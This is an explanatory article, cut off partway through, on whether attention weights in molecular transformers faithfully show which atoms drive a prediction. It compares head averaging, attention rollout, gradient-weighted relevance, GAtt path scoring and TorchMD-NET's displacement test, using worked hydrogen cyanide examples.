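# Do Attention Weights Show Which Atoms a Molecular Transformer Relies On?

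## How a transformer reads a molecule, and what relying on an atom means

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a set of pieces, called tokens, and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Chemists now train transformers to predict a molecule's energy, solubility or toxicity, or the course of a reaction. In many of these models, each token is an atom.

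When the network updates one atom's vector, it multiplies the information from each atom by an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. These weights are easy to read out of a trained model, so many papers use them to colour a drawing of the molecule and take the dark atoms to be the ones behind the model's answer. It is an open question whether the answer depends on those atoms.

A typical picture appears in *A Pre-trained Reaction Embedding Descriptor Capturing Bond Transformation Patterns* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues trained a model on more than 13 million reactions to tell real ones from fictitious ones, then gave it a bromination, in which a bromine atom moves from a reagent onto a carbon atom of a thiophene compound (thiophene is a five-membered ring containing sulphur). In the coloured drawing, the carbon that receives the bromine is the darkest atom of its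 molecule, and the bromine is the darkest atom of the reagent. They conclude that the model "spontaneously assigns greater focus to the key sites". The picture is persuasive because a chemist would pick the same two atoms.

It is less clear which weights the colours show. The main text calls them self-attention weights, but self-attention in this architecture runs between whole molecules. The weights on single atoms belong to a separate pooling layer, which merges a molecule's atoms into one vector. The appendix names these pooling weights instead.

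Other papers make the same claim in general terms. *A universal foundation model for transfer learning in molecular crystals* states that higher attention scores "indicate greater importance for the model's prediction". Zhang and Lapkin (2026), in *Enhancing molecular property prediction of transformer models with dual graph representation*, describe insights into "the model's decision-making", though they first multiply the attention by a measure of how sensitive the prediction is.

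### How the molecule gets in

One way to give a transformer a molecule is as text in SMILES notation, which writes the molecule as a line of characters. The same molecule can be written in several ways, so ethanol is CCO or, starting from the other end, OCC. Abdel-Aty and Gould (2022), in *Large-Scale Distributed Training of Transformers for Chemical Fingerprinting*, trained a transformer on over a billion molecules written this way. Their software learns from the data where to split the line into tokens, so a token may not match a single atom. In their attention map of aspirin, the carbon of one carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) shares the token "CC" with its neighbour, so the attention weights can't be separated between the two carbons. Other weights fall on brackets and ring digits, which are not atoms.

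A bond graph avoids this. Atoms are the nodes, bonds are the links between them, and each atom is one token. *Molecule Attention Transformer* (Maziarka, Danel and colleagues, 2020) describes each atom with 26 numbers, which encode properties such as its element, its charge and whether it is in a ring. A plain transformer has no information about which atoms share a bond, so the paper's model adds two fixed matrices to the learned attention weights, one for the bonds and one for the distances between atoms. The number that multiplies an atom's information is therefore a sum of three terms, and a map of the learned weights shows only one of them. Zhang and Lapkin add a second graph alongside the first, with bonds as the nodes and atoms as the links.

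Models of energies and forces usually need the molecule's shape, so each atom enters with its element and its position in space. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) feed these inputs to an unmodified transformer, along with tokens for the molecule's total charge and spin. In *Methyl Cation Affinity and Methyl Anion Affinity Prediction Using Uni-Mol-Based Models*, Iwasaki, Sato and Miyao (2026) adapt Uni-Mol to predict how readily an atom reacts. Uni-Mol also takes positions, but it includes a term for the distance between two atoms in the attention weight.

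### One update of one atom

The core computation is much the same in all of these. From each atom's vector the network makes three new ones by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the atom receiving the update. The network compares it with the key of every atom to get the weights, and the values are the information it passes along. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once:

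Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a query. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For one receiving atom i and one sending atom j, the weight is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

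and the update for atom i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, the values added up in proportion to their weights.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a transformer is updating the carbon in hydrogen cyanide, H–C≡N. Each query and key has four entries, so √d is 2, and the dot products of carbon's query with the keys of H, C and N are 0, 2 and 4.

| Sending atom | Score (dot product / 2) | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
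|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (6, 0) | (0.54, 0) |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| N | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.20) |

The update is the sum of the last column, (0.54, 0.44). Hydrogen contributes more than twice as much to it as nitrogen does, because hydrogen's value vector is twenty times as long, but an attention map would show nitrogen dark and hydrogen almost white.

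This happens in BERT, a language model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted value vector. The marker that separates two passages of text gets very large attention weights, but its value vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it adds little. The arithmetic isn't specific to text, so the same could happen in a molecular transformer.

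### What a single matrix leaves out

The table describes one attention head. Each layer has several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and attention weights, and a model has several layers. Abdel-Aty and Gould's network has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for one molecule. They print three for aspirin and say that not all heads seem to learn useful chemical features. When a figure shows only a few heads, the choice of heads can determine which atoms appear dark.

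The network then adds the update to the atom's old vector instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection. If carbon's vector was (3, 2), it becomes (3.54, 2.44), which is still mostly the old vector. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in BERT-base. Going by the attention weights alone, 97.1% of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. The figure falls to 85.2% after counting the lengths of the values, to 22.3% after also counting the residual connection, and to 18.8% after including the normalization step that follows, which rescales the vector. These are averages over tokens and layers, and the last measure ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. The figures may well differ for molecular transformers, but they can't be worked out from a map of the attention weights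 alone.

After attention, each layer passes every atom's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. No information moves between atoms in this step, so there are no attention weights to plot. The step can still amplify, suppress or recombine what attention brought in, and the 18.8% figure does not cover this step.

Stacking layers makes attention weights harder to interpret because, after one layer, carbon's vector already contains some information from hydrogen and nitrogen. A later layer's weight on "carbon" is a weight on that mixture, which is why some papers multiply the layers' attention matrices together, as attention rollout does, before colouring the atoms. Iwasaki and colleagues instead average the heads of the last layer and colour the molecule with the weights in the row of the atom whose reactivity they predict. They argue that the prediction step after the transformer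 uses only that atom's vector, so no atoms interact there. That is correct and makes the row a sensible choice, but the colours still leave out the earlier layers, the values and the residual connection.

Many attention maps in chemistry come from a related design, the graph attention network, introduced by Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) in *Graph Attention Networks*. It gives each node weights only for itself and its direct neighbours, and it computes the scores with a small learned function of the two vectors instead of a dot product of query and key. In hydrogen cyanide, there would be no weight between hydrogen and nitrogen in any layer, and nitrogen's information would need two layers to reach hydrogen through carbon. Softmax also runs only over the neighbourhood, so hydrogen's weights sum to 1 across two atoms and carbon's across three. A weight of 0.5 is therefore average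 for hydrogen but high for carbon.

### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A model relies on an atom if changing or removing that atom's information would change the model's output. An attention weight describes one step inside the computation. The two are easy to confuse. *A Contrastive-Learning-Based Pre-Training Framework for Optical Property Prediction of Low-Data Rhodamines*, which applies a graph attention network to dyes, correctly explains that a coefficient reflects a neighbour's importance when the network updates one atom. But the next sentence says the weights show each bond's contribution "to the final prediction", which leaves out all the computation between the update and the prediction.

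Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter. They argue that human judgement cannot be the test, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so agreement with experts measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

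*HYG-mol*, a 2026 paper on property prediction, compares attention weights for four drug molecules with features that a commercial program marks as relevant to binding. For dexamfetamine, the highest weight, 0.900, falls on the amine group and the next, 0.650, on the benzene ring, and the program marks both. The match means the weights follow chemistry that people recognise. But the program's marks don't depend on the model, so the model could produce the same weights and compute its answer from something else.

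Faithfulness is much harder to establish. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls it an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the substitute tests can give different results for different tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept degrees of faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and someone looking for a counterexample will always find one.

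Experiments on attention weights ask three things that are easy to mix up:

- Do the weights respond to a change in the molecule?
- Does the output respond to that change?
- Does the output respond to a change in the weights?

Answering yes to the first two questions on the list does not settle the last one. The attention weights and the output both depend on the same molecule, so they can change together even if the output hardly depends on the weights.

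A yes to the last question also needs care, as hydrogen cyanide shows. If we delete nitrogen's value but keep its weight, carbon's update changes only slightly, from (0.54, 0.44) to (0.54, 0.24). If we instead delete the weight and renormalize the rest with softmax, hydrogen's weight triples to 0.27 and the update jumps to (1.61, 0.73). Nitrogen's large weight mattered mainly because it kept hydrogen's weight low, and almost none of nitrogen's own content reached the carbon. Some models have a token to absorb weight in this way. Maziarka and colleagues add a dummy node, bonded to nothing, and find that many heads put nearly all their weight on it.

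The thiophene picture answers none of the three questions, since it shows one reaction with nothing altered.

To find out whether the output responds to an atom, the most direct method is masking: hide or remove the atom, or a whole fragment, and measure the change in the output. The difficulty is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that a score can drop for that reason alone. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from an empty baseline input x′ to the real input x and adds up the gradients, that is, how strongly the output F reacts to each input number along the way:

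IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), but other scores with the same sum can also be reasonable. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method from economics splits it evenly. Atoms that matter only in combination pose the same problem for any method that gives each atom a single score.

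In ablation, researchers switch off part of the model, such as an attention head, and measure how the output changes while the molecule stays the same. A looser version removes the part before training. When Maziarka and colleagues trained their model without the learned attention term, its error on FreeSolv, a dataset of energies for dissolving molecules in water, rose from 0.250 to 0.329. Removing the distances instead raised it only to 0.281. So the learned attention helps this network on that task, regardless of which atoms get the most weight. Results from language models are less encouraging. Kobayashi and colleagues cite several studies in which discarding the learned attention patterns left performance the same or even improved it.

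## How attention matrices are turned into a score for each atom

A transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads computes 48 attention matrices for each molecule. Aspirin has 13 non-hydrogen atoms, so with one token per atom the model produces 48 × 13 × 13 = 8,112 attention weights for it. A drawing that colours each atom by its score needs only 13 numbers. Researchers have several ways to reduce the weights to 13 scores, and the choice of method can change which atom scores highest.

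### One head, or all of them

The crudest way is to look through the matrices and print one that makes chemical sense. Abdel-Aty and Gould, for example, print three of 144 maps of aspirin, which requires some choice of this kind. Picking by eye assumes that if a chemist can read a head's pattern, the output depends on that head. The procedure doesn't test this assumption, and with dozens of maps, one may well look sensible by chance.

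Averaging the 8 heads in each layer avoids having to choose one and leaves 6 matrices, one per layer. Each row still adds up to 1, as in an ordinary attention matrix. But averaging assumes that every head matters equally. Suppose one head puts nearly all its weight on an oxygen and another on a methyl carbon. The average gives both atoms about equal weight, even if the later layers ignore the second head's output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, reject simple averaging for this reason. They cite evidence that heads differ in importance and conclude that the averaged maps are distorted.

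### Columns and rows

An averaged matrix still has one number for every pair of atoms. A row shows where one atom gets its information, and a column shows how much one atom sends to all the others. Softmax makes every row sum to 1, so row sums can't distinguish one atom from another. Researchers who want one number per atom therefore add up or average each column to measure the attention that atom receives. An atom whose column sums to 1 receives an average amount of attention.

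Column scores weight all receiving atoms equally. This suits a model that averages the vectors of all its atoms at the end, since each row of the last layer then contributes equally to the output. It poorly suits a model that predicts from a single atom's vector, such as the reactivity model of Iwasaki and colleagues, because a column sum fully counts every row of the last layer, even though most of them do not affect the output.

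Many transformers have a summary token, an extra token that doesn't represent an atom. It collects information from the other tokens, and the model makes its prediction from the summary token's vector alone. The weights in that token's row of the attention matrix are therefore used as the atom scores. Kengkanna and Ohue (2023), in *Enhancing Model Learning and Interpretation using Multiple Molecular Graph Representations*, do the same in a graph network, with a "super-node" linked to every atom.

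If a model has no readout token, researchers can add one, but the resulting map then describes the changed model rather than the original. Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024), in *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?*, worked with MegaMolBART, a transformer trained on about 1.45 billion SMILES strings, which normally averages its token vectors. Averaging spreads the credit for a prediction evenly over all tokens, and they wanted to trace it back to single ones, so they put a readout token in front of each string and retrained the network to predict solubility from it. The average error on a random test set was 0.622 (in the logarithm of solubility), slightly worse than the 0.595 for the retrained version with averaging.

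Using only the last layer's summary row also assumes that, after five layers of mixing, each token's vector still mainly describes its own token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a language model with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In the examples they plot, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer, so the last layer's row gave little indication of which word mattered.

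### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy is to trace the weights back to the input. They start from the residual connection, which adds each update to the old vector. If A is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and V holds the token vectors, they approximate the layer as V + AV, or (I + A)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving this makes the rows sum to 1 again:

Â = ½A + ½I

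Rollout then multiplies these matrices over all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â(L) · Â(L−1) ··· Â(1)

Each entry of R is a sum over all the routes by which one token's information can reach another. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Multiplying the weights treats each one as the share of information passed on at that step.

The next example uses hydrogen cyanide again, with two layers, one head and new invented weights. Each line corresponds to the atom that receives the update.

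| Receiving atom | Layer 1: from H | from C | from N | Layer 2: from H | from C | from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| N | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model predicts from carbon's final vector. In layer 2, carbon's row is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so hydrogen ranks first with a weight of 0.6.

For rollout, we halve every weight and add 0.5 wherever an atom meets itself. Carbon's row in layer 2 becomes (0.30, 0.55, 0.15). In layer 1, the weights on nitrogen become 0.40 for hydrogen, 0.35 for carbon and 0.90 for nitrogen itself. Nitrogen's information can reach carbon's final vector by three routes:

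- through hydrogen: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12
- into carbon in layer 1, then staying there: 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.19
- staying on nitrogen in layer 1, then moving to carbon: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.14

Together they give nitrogen 0.45. The same sum gives carbon 0.35 and hydrogen 0.20, so hydrogen and nitrogen have switched order. By this accounting, 40% of the information in hydrogen's vector already comes from nitrogen when carbon attends to hydrogen in layer 2.

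| Score | H | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, carbon's row | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2, column average | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Rollout, carbon's row | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Rollout, column average | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The four rows contain three different rankings, all from the same two matrices.

Rollout relies on a rough approximation of each layer. It weights attention and the residual connection equally in every layer of every model. In BERT, this would mean that about 49% of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, more than twice the share Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Rollout also ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so a token with a large attention weight gets a high score even if its value vector is tiny. It leaves out the normalization and feed-forward steps as well. Finally, treating weights as shares requires them to be positive and add up to 1,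 but the weights in TorchMD-NET, a model that predicts energies and forces, can be negative.

Even so, following the weights back helped on the verb task. When Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time, the change in the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout scores and 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights. The gain nearly vanished for a larger model trained to judge whether a film review is positive. For that model, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither is a good guide to what affects the output. They also treated the weights as the capacities of pipes and computed the largest possible flow, which did about as well as rollout or slightly better but takes far longer.

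In *BiScale-GTR*, Yang and Daescu (2026) applied rollout to a molecular transformer, again with 6 layers and 8 heads, and tested it by removing fragments. Their tokens are fragments of a molecule, and a graph network passes information along the bonds before the transformer starts. In the version they use for most datasets, this network covers the whole molecule, so a fragment's vector already contains information about its neighbours when it enters the first attention layer. Rollout starts at that layer and attributes everything in the vector to the fragment itself.

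Depth creates another problem. Multiplying matrices whose rows are positive and sum to 1 tends to make the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows of a matrix:

κ(R) = ½ maxᵢₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

The coefficient κ is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have nothing in common. In the hydrogen cyanide example, κ is 0.55 for layer 1 and 0.27 for the two layers combined. The κ of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their κ values, so if we stacked these two layers three times to make six layers, κ would be about 0.02 at most. The rows for hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen would then be practically the same, so carbon's row would contain almost no information specific to carbon.

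This does give column scores a clear meaning. The column averages of R form its average row, and Biccari and colleagues show that, for n tokens, the total difference between any row and this average is at most 2κ(n − 1)/n. When κ is small, reading any single row therefore gives nearly the same scores as averaging the columns. In their transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolite measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. But they warn that this is not evidence of learning, since multiplying the matrices can be enough to cause it. Their rollout scores agreed with a gradient-based attribution on some of the top variables, but only weakly over the full ranking. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads and advise against reading it as a faithful attribution.

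### Weighting each matrix by the gradient

Everything so far uses the attention weights alone, so a model that predicts both toxicity and solubility from the same summary token would get one map for both. Chefer and colleagues bring in the output. They pick one output y, such as the score for the class "toxic", and compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight, meaning how much y would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. For each layer, they then calculate

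Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ∇A is the matrix of gradients, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. The relevance matrix R begins as the identity, and each layer from first to last adds to it:

R ← R + ĀR

The term R represents the residual connection, and ĀR carries the relevance from earlier layers through the current one. After the final update, the summary token's row of R holds the scores.

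Hödl and colleagues applied this method to SMILES strings with few changes. They run a molecule through the six layers once, save each layer's eight attention matrices, backpropagate gradients from the predicted solubility, and read the row for their readout token. Their regression model has only one output, so they don't have to choose a class to compute gradients for.

The gradient repairs one of rollout's omissions. Atom i's update is uᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, so the gradient for the weight αᵢⱼ is the dot product of the value vⱼ with the output's sensitivity to uᵢ. The values are back in the score, along with everything that happens between the update and the output. Go back to the first hydrogen cyanide example, where hydrogen's long value outweighed nitrogen's larger attention weight. Imagine two outputs computed from carbon's update there, one the sum of its two entries, u₁ + u₂, and the other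 the difference, u₂ − u₁:

| Sending atom | Attention weight | Weight × gradient for u₁ + u₂ | Weight × gradient for u₂ − u₁ | The latter with negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.09 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| N | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the sum, hydrogen now correctly ranks first. The two outputs also get different maps even though their attention weights are identical, a result that no method based on the weights alone could produce.

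The last column keeps only positive values, which hides atoms that lower the output. Hydrogen has the strongest effect on u₂ − u₁, but it lowers that output, so it scores zero and would appear white, like an atom with no influence. This is a serious gap for a property like solubility, because a chemist wants to see the greasy parts of a molecule that reduce it as well as the parts that raise it, and the model relies on both by the definition of reliance used here.

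Hödl and colleagues ran into this when they separated the entries of the readout token's final vector that raise the predicted solubility from those that lower it, and traced each group back to the input. Tracing the entries that lower it gave every token zero relevance, although those entries make up a significant part of the prediction. The gradients at the attention heads were all zero in that case. Removing negatives can't by itself explain those zeros, because it happens only after the gradients are computed.

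The order of the steps also affects the score. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for letting contributions accumulate when they should cancel. They take this point from their earlier paper, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), whose method also combined relevance with gradients for a chosen class. But they remove negative values in each head before averaging across heads, which can also prevent cancellation. If an oxygen raises the output by 0.3 through one head and lowers it by 0.3 through another, the net effect is zero, but averaging over the two heads still gives the oxygen a score of 0.15.

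### Adding up paths in a graph attention network

In a graph attention network, an atom attends only to itself and its direct neighbours, so the attention weights have to be turned into atom scores differently. Papers that use attention to explain these networks have mostly averaged each bond's weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that this average ignores where in the computation each weight is applied.

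Suppose a two-layer network makes a prediction for the hydrogen in hydrogen cyanide, where information from nitrogen can reach hydrogen only through carbon. Plain averaging counts the layer 2 weight from nitrogen to carbon, even though that weight doesn't affect the prediction. It changes carbon's vector only after the network has last used that vector to update hydrogen's.

Shin and colleagues' method, GAtt, starts at the atom in question and works backwards through the layers. This produces a tree of all the steps that feed its final vector, which they call the computation tree. A bond can occur in it several times. Each time, GAtt takes the bond's attention weight and multiplies it by all the weights that lie between that point and the end, then adds up the results. For the link from atom i to atom j and a prediction at atom v, the score is

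φ = Σₘ [A(L) ··· A(m+1)]ᵥⱼ · [A(m)]ⱼᵢ

where the sum runs over the layers m, and the product in the first bracket is the identity matrix for the last layer. With invented weights for hydrogen cyanide:

| Link | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Plain average | GAtt score for hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon to hydrogen | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94 |
| Nitrogen to carbon | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

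The 0.6 is hydrogen's attention weight on itself in layer 2, which preserves the information it received from carbon in layer 1. Plain averaging ranks the nitrogen–carbon link first, but GAtt ranks it far lower.

GAtt's multiplication resembles rollout's, but GAtt doesn't need to add an identity matrix because each atom already has an attention weight for itself. GAtt also scores links rather than atoms, so colouring atoms requires another rule to divide each bond's score between its two atoms.

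To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues picked 100 nodes in each of seven networks, four citation networks of scientific papers and three networks of university web pages. They set the attention score of each link that feeds a node to zero before softmax, one link at a time, and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and each method's scores for a two-layer graph attention network.

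| Dataset | GAtt | Plain average over layers | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.88 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Arxiv (citations) | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 0.81 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Texas (web pages) | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.08 |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Multiplying along the path and adding up a link's occurrences both contribute to GAtt's correlation. In a three-layer network on Cora, the correlation was 0.86 with both, 0.64 without the multiplication, and 0.69 when the occurrences were averaged instead of added. Plain averaging reached 0.10.

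These differences are large, but the test favors attention. It changes an attention score without changing the node's own information, so it measures whether the output responds to the weights. Setting a score to zero before softmax also doesn't remove the link, which keeps some weight. If the score was negative, the weight increases.

The result also depends heavily on the network. GATv2 is a variant that, unlike the original design, can rank neighbours differently depending on which node is being updated. With two layers of GATv2, GAtt's correlations on the same seven datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. GAtt was still much better than plain averaging at predicting whether the predicted class would change, but its scores were only weakly related to the size of the effect.

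Adding heads also lowered the correlation. Shin and colleagues averaged the heads before applying GAtt, and in three-layer networks on Pubmed the correlation dropped from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight. They suspect that some of the extra heads do nothing useful. That is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which keeping just one of four heads in each layer gave almost the same correlation whichever head they kept. They concluded from it that the heads were probably much alike.

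Shin and colleagues compared scoring methods on two artificial networks in which the links that matter are known. In the first, the task is to find the distance to the nearest infected node, so the links that matter are those on the path from that node. They measured how often a link on the path scores higher than a link off it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a three-layer graph attention network, GAtt reached 0.998, integrated gradients 0.947 and plain averaging 0.879. In the second network, where the links that matter form small house shapes, GAtt scored 0.959 and plain averaging 0.798.

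Only one of their datasets, MUTAG, contains molecules. It labels compounds by whether they cause mutations, and a three-layer network classifies each molecule after adding up the vectors of its atoms. GAtt likewise adds up a bond's scores over all the atoms as targets. On the same scale from chance to perfect, GAtt scored 0.869 at predicting which bonds would flip the classification. For this network, plain averaging, the usual way of colouring bonds by attention, did no better than random scores (0.473 against 0.494).

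### From tokens to atoms

Scoring atoms takes one more step when the model reads SMILES, because many of the tokens are not atoms. Aspirin, for example, can be written as CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. If every character is a token, this gives 21 tokens for 13 atoms. The other eight are four brackets, two double-bond signs and two ring digits. If attention were spread evenly, 38% of the weight would fall on these eight tokens.

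The simplest solution is to leave out the scores of tokens that aren't atoms, and Hödl and colleagues' drawings show the relevance of the atom tokens only. The dropped scores may be meaningful, though. The double-bond sign distinguishes a carbonyl group from an alcohol in the string, and a model may well store information about the carbonyl at that token. If a researcher then rescales the atom scores to add up to 1, the drawing no longer shows that anything is missing.

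The alternative is to reassign the scores of non-atom tokens to atoms. A bond sign could give half its score to the atom at each end. The two ring digits in aspirin together mark the one bond that closes the ring, so their scores could go to the two carbons they follow. Parentheses are harder to assign because they mark where a branch begins and ends and belong to no particular atom. Hydrogens usually have no token in SMILES, so they get no score under any of these rules.

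Tokens that cover several atoms raise the opposite problem. Yang and Daescu pass a fragment's score back to its atoms, so the scores can't distinguish atoms within the same fragment. If every atom gets the full score, a large fragment also takes up more of the picture than a small one with the same score. Dividing the score by the number of atoms keeps the fragment's total fixed. Hödl and colleagues do this for the substructures of a simpler model they use for comparison. Kengkanna and Ohue represent each molecule as two graphs, one of atoms and one of larger groups. They map the group weights back to the atoms and keep the higher of each atom's two weights.

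The last step is to turn scores into colours. Softmax weights sum to 1, so the average weight is 0.1 in a molecule with 10 tokens and 0.02 in one with 50. Raw weights from different molecules therefore can't share a colour scale. Kengkanna and Ohue rescale the weights so that the lowest in each molecule becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Weights of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, and get the same colours as weights of 0.05, 0.33 and 0.61 would. Yang and Daescu colour by rank, which spaces the fragments evenly from 0 to 1 regardless of how far apart their scores are.

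## Displacing one atom at a time in TorchMD-NET

In *TorchMD-NET*, Thölke and De Fabritiis (2022) tested whether attention weights respond when an atom moves. Their model is an interatomic potential, which predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from the element and position of every atom. Moving an atom away from its resting position raises the energy, so they expected the model to give a displaced atom more attention.

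They trained the same basic design on three datasets, which differ in whether they include atoms displaced from their equilibrium positions. QM9 contains small organic molecules, each at its equilibrium geometry, where the energy is at a minimum and the force on every atom is zero. MD17 contains snapshots from simulations of eight molecules in motion, and each molecule gets its own model. ANI-1 is far more varied. Smith, Isayev and Roitberg (2017), in *ANI-1, A data set of 20 million calculated off-equilibrium conformations*, built it by shifting the atoms of molecules at equilibrium by random amounts along the molecules' natural vibrations.

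| Training set | Geometries used for training | Trained on | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 110,000, all at equilibrium | Energy | 8 | 6.87 million |
| MD17 | 950 snapshots per model | Energy and forces | 6 | 1.34 million |
| ANI-1 | About 17.6 million, distorted | Energy | 6 | 1.34 million |

The QM9 model is five times as large as the others, and only the MD17 models were trained on forces. The training geometries are therefore one of several possible causes of any difference in attention between two models.

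### An attention weight with the distance built in

TorchMD-NET computes a query for the receiving atom i and a key for the sending atom j, as other transformers do. It then multiplies the two, entry by entry, with a third vector D, which it computes from the distance between the atoms:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢₖ Kⱼₖ Dᵢⱼₖ

Aᵢⱼ = SiLU(sᵢⱼ) · φ(dᵢⱼ)

To get D, the network turns the distance into 32 or 64 numbers, each of which peaks at a different distance, and passes them through a learned layer. SiLU is the function s / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The last factor is a fixed cutoff,

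φ(d) = ½ (cos(πd / 5) + 1),

which falls smoothly from 1 at zero distance to 0 at 5 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Atoms further apart than that don't exchange information directly.

TorchMD-NET uses SiLU instead of softmax because with softmax, an atom's weight would drop abruptly to zero as the atom moved past the 5 Å cutoff. Softmax gives a positive weight even to an atom with a score of zero, while SiLU gives that atom a weight of zero.

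Weights can therefore be negative or exceed 1. For example, scores of −1.3, 0 and 2 become −0.28, 0 and 1.76 before the cutoff. The weights also don't add up to 1, so a weight of 0.5 isn't a share of a total, and raising one weight doesn't change the others. A negative weight still passes on the sender's information, but with the sign reversed, so Thölke and De Fabritiis compare absolute values in their displacement test.

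### Attention between pairs of elements

Before moving any atoms, the researchers looked at which elements receive the most attention weight. They ran each model on its test molecules, used attention rollout to combine the weights from all heads and layers into one matrix per molecule, and averaged the entries for each pair of elements. Each pair of different elements has two scores, such as carbon attending to hydrogen and hydrogen attending to carbon.

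They compared these scores with bond frequencies to check that attention didn't simply reflect how common each pair was. An element's bond frequencies are the fractions of its bonds that lead to each other element. In the QM9 model, attention went mostly to carbon and very little went to hydrogen, although hydrogen is abundant in these molecules. In the ANI-1 model and most of the MD17 models, hydrogen received a lot of attention. The models for aspirin, malondialdehyde and uracil also attended strongly to oxygen.

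Bond frequency is a weak control, though. Two hydrogens on the same carbon are about 1.8 Å apart, well within the cutoff, so the network can put weight on that pair. Their bond frequency is zero because they never bond with each other. The typical distance between the two elements would be a more useful baseline, because distance is an input to the weight.

The paper's drawings of individual molecules make a better comparison. They show the ten largest weights from the QM9, uracil and ANI-1 models on the same molecules. The QM9 model's largest weights are mostly between carbons, while those of the other two models are mainly between hydrogen and carbon or oxygen. Since the molecules are the same, the difference must come from the models.

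### Moving one atom by 0.4 Å

The displacement test in the TorchMD-NET paper used QM9 test molecules made only of hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, the three elements in aspirin, so that it could include the MD17 aspirin model. It moved one atom 0.4 Å, more than a third of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond, in a random direction. It then compared the absolute attention weights involving that atom with the remaining weights, after normalizing within each molecule.

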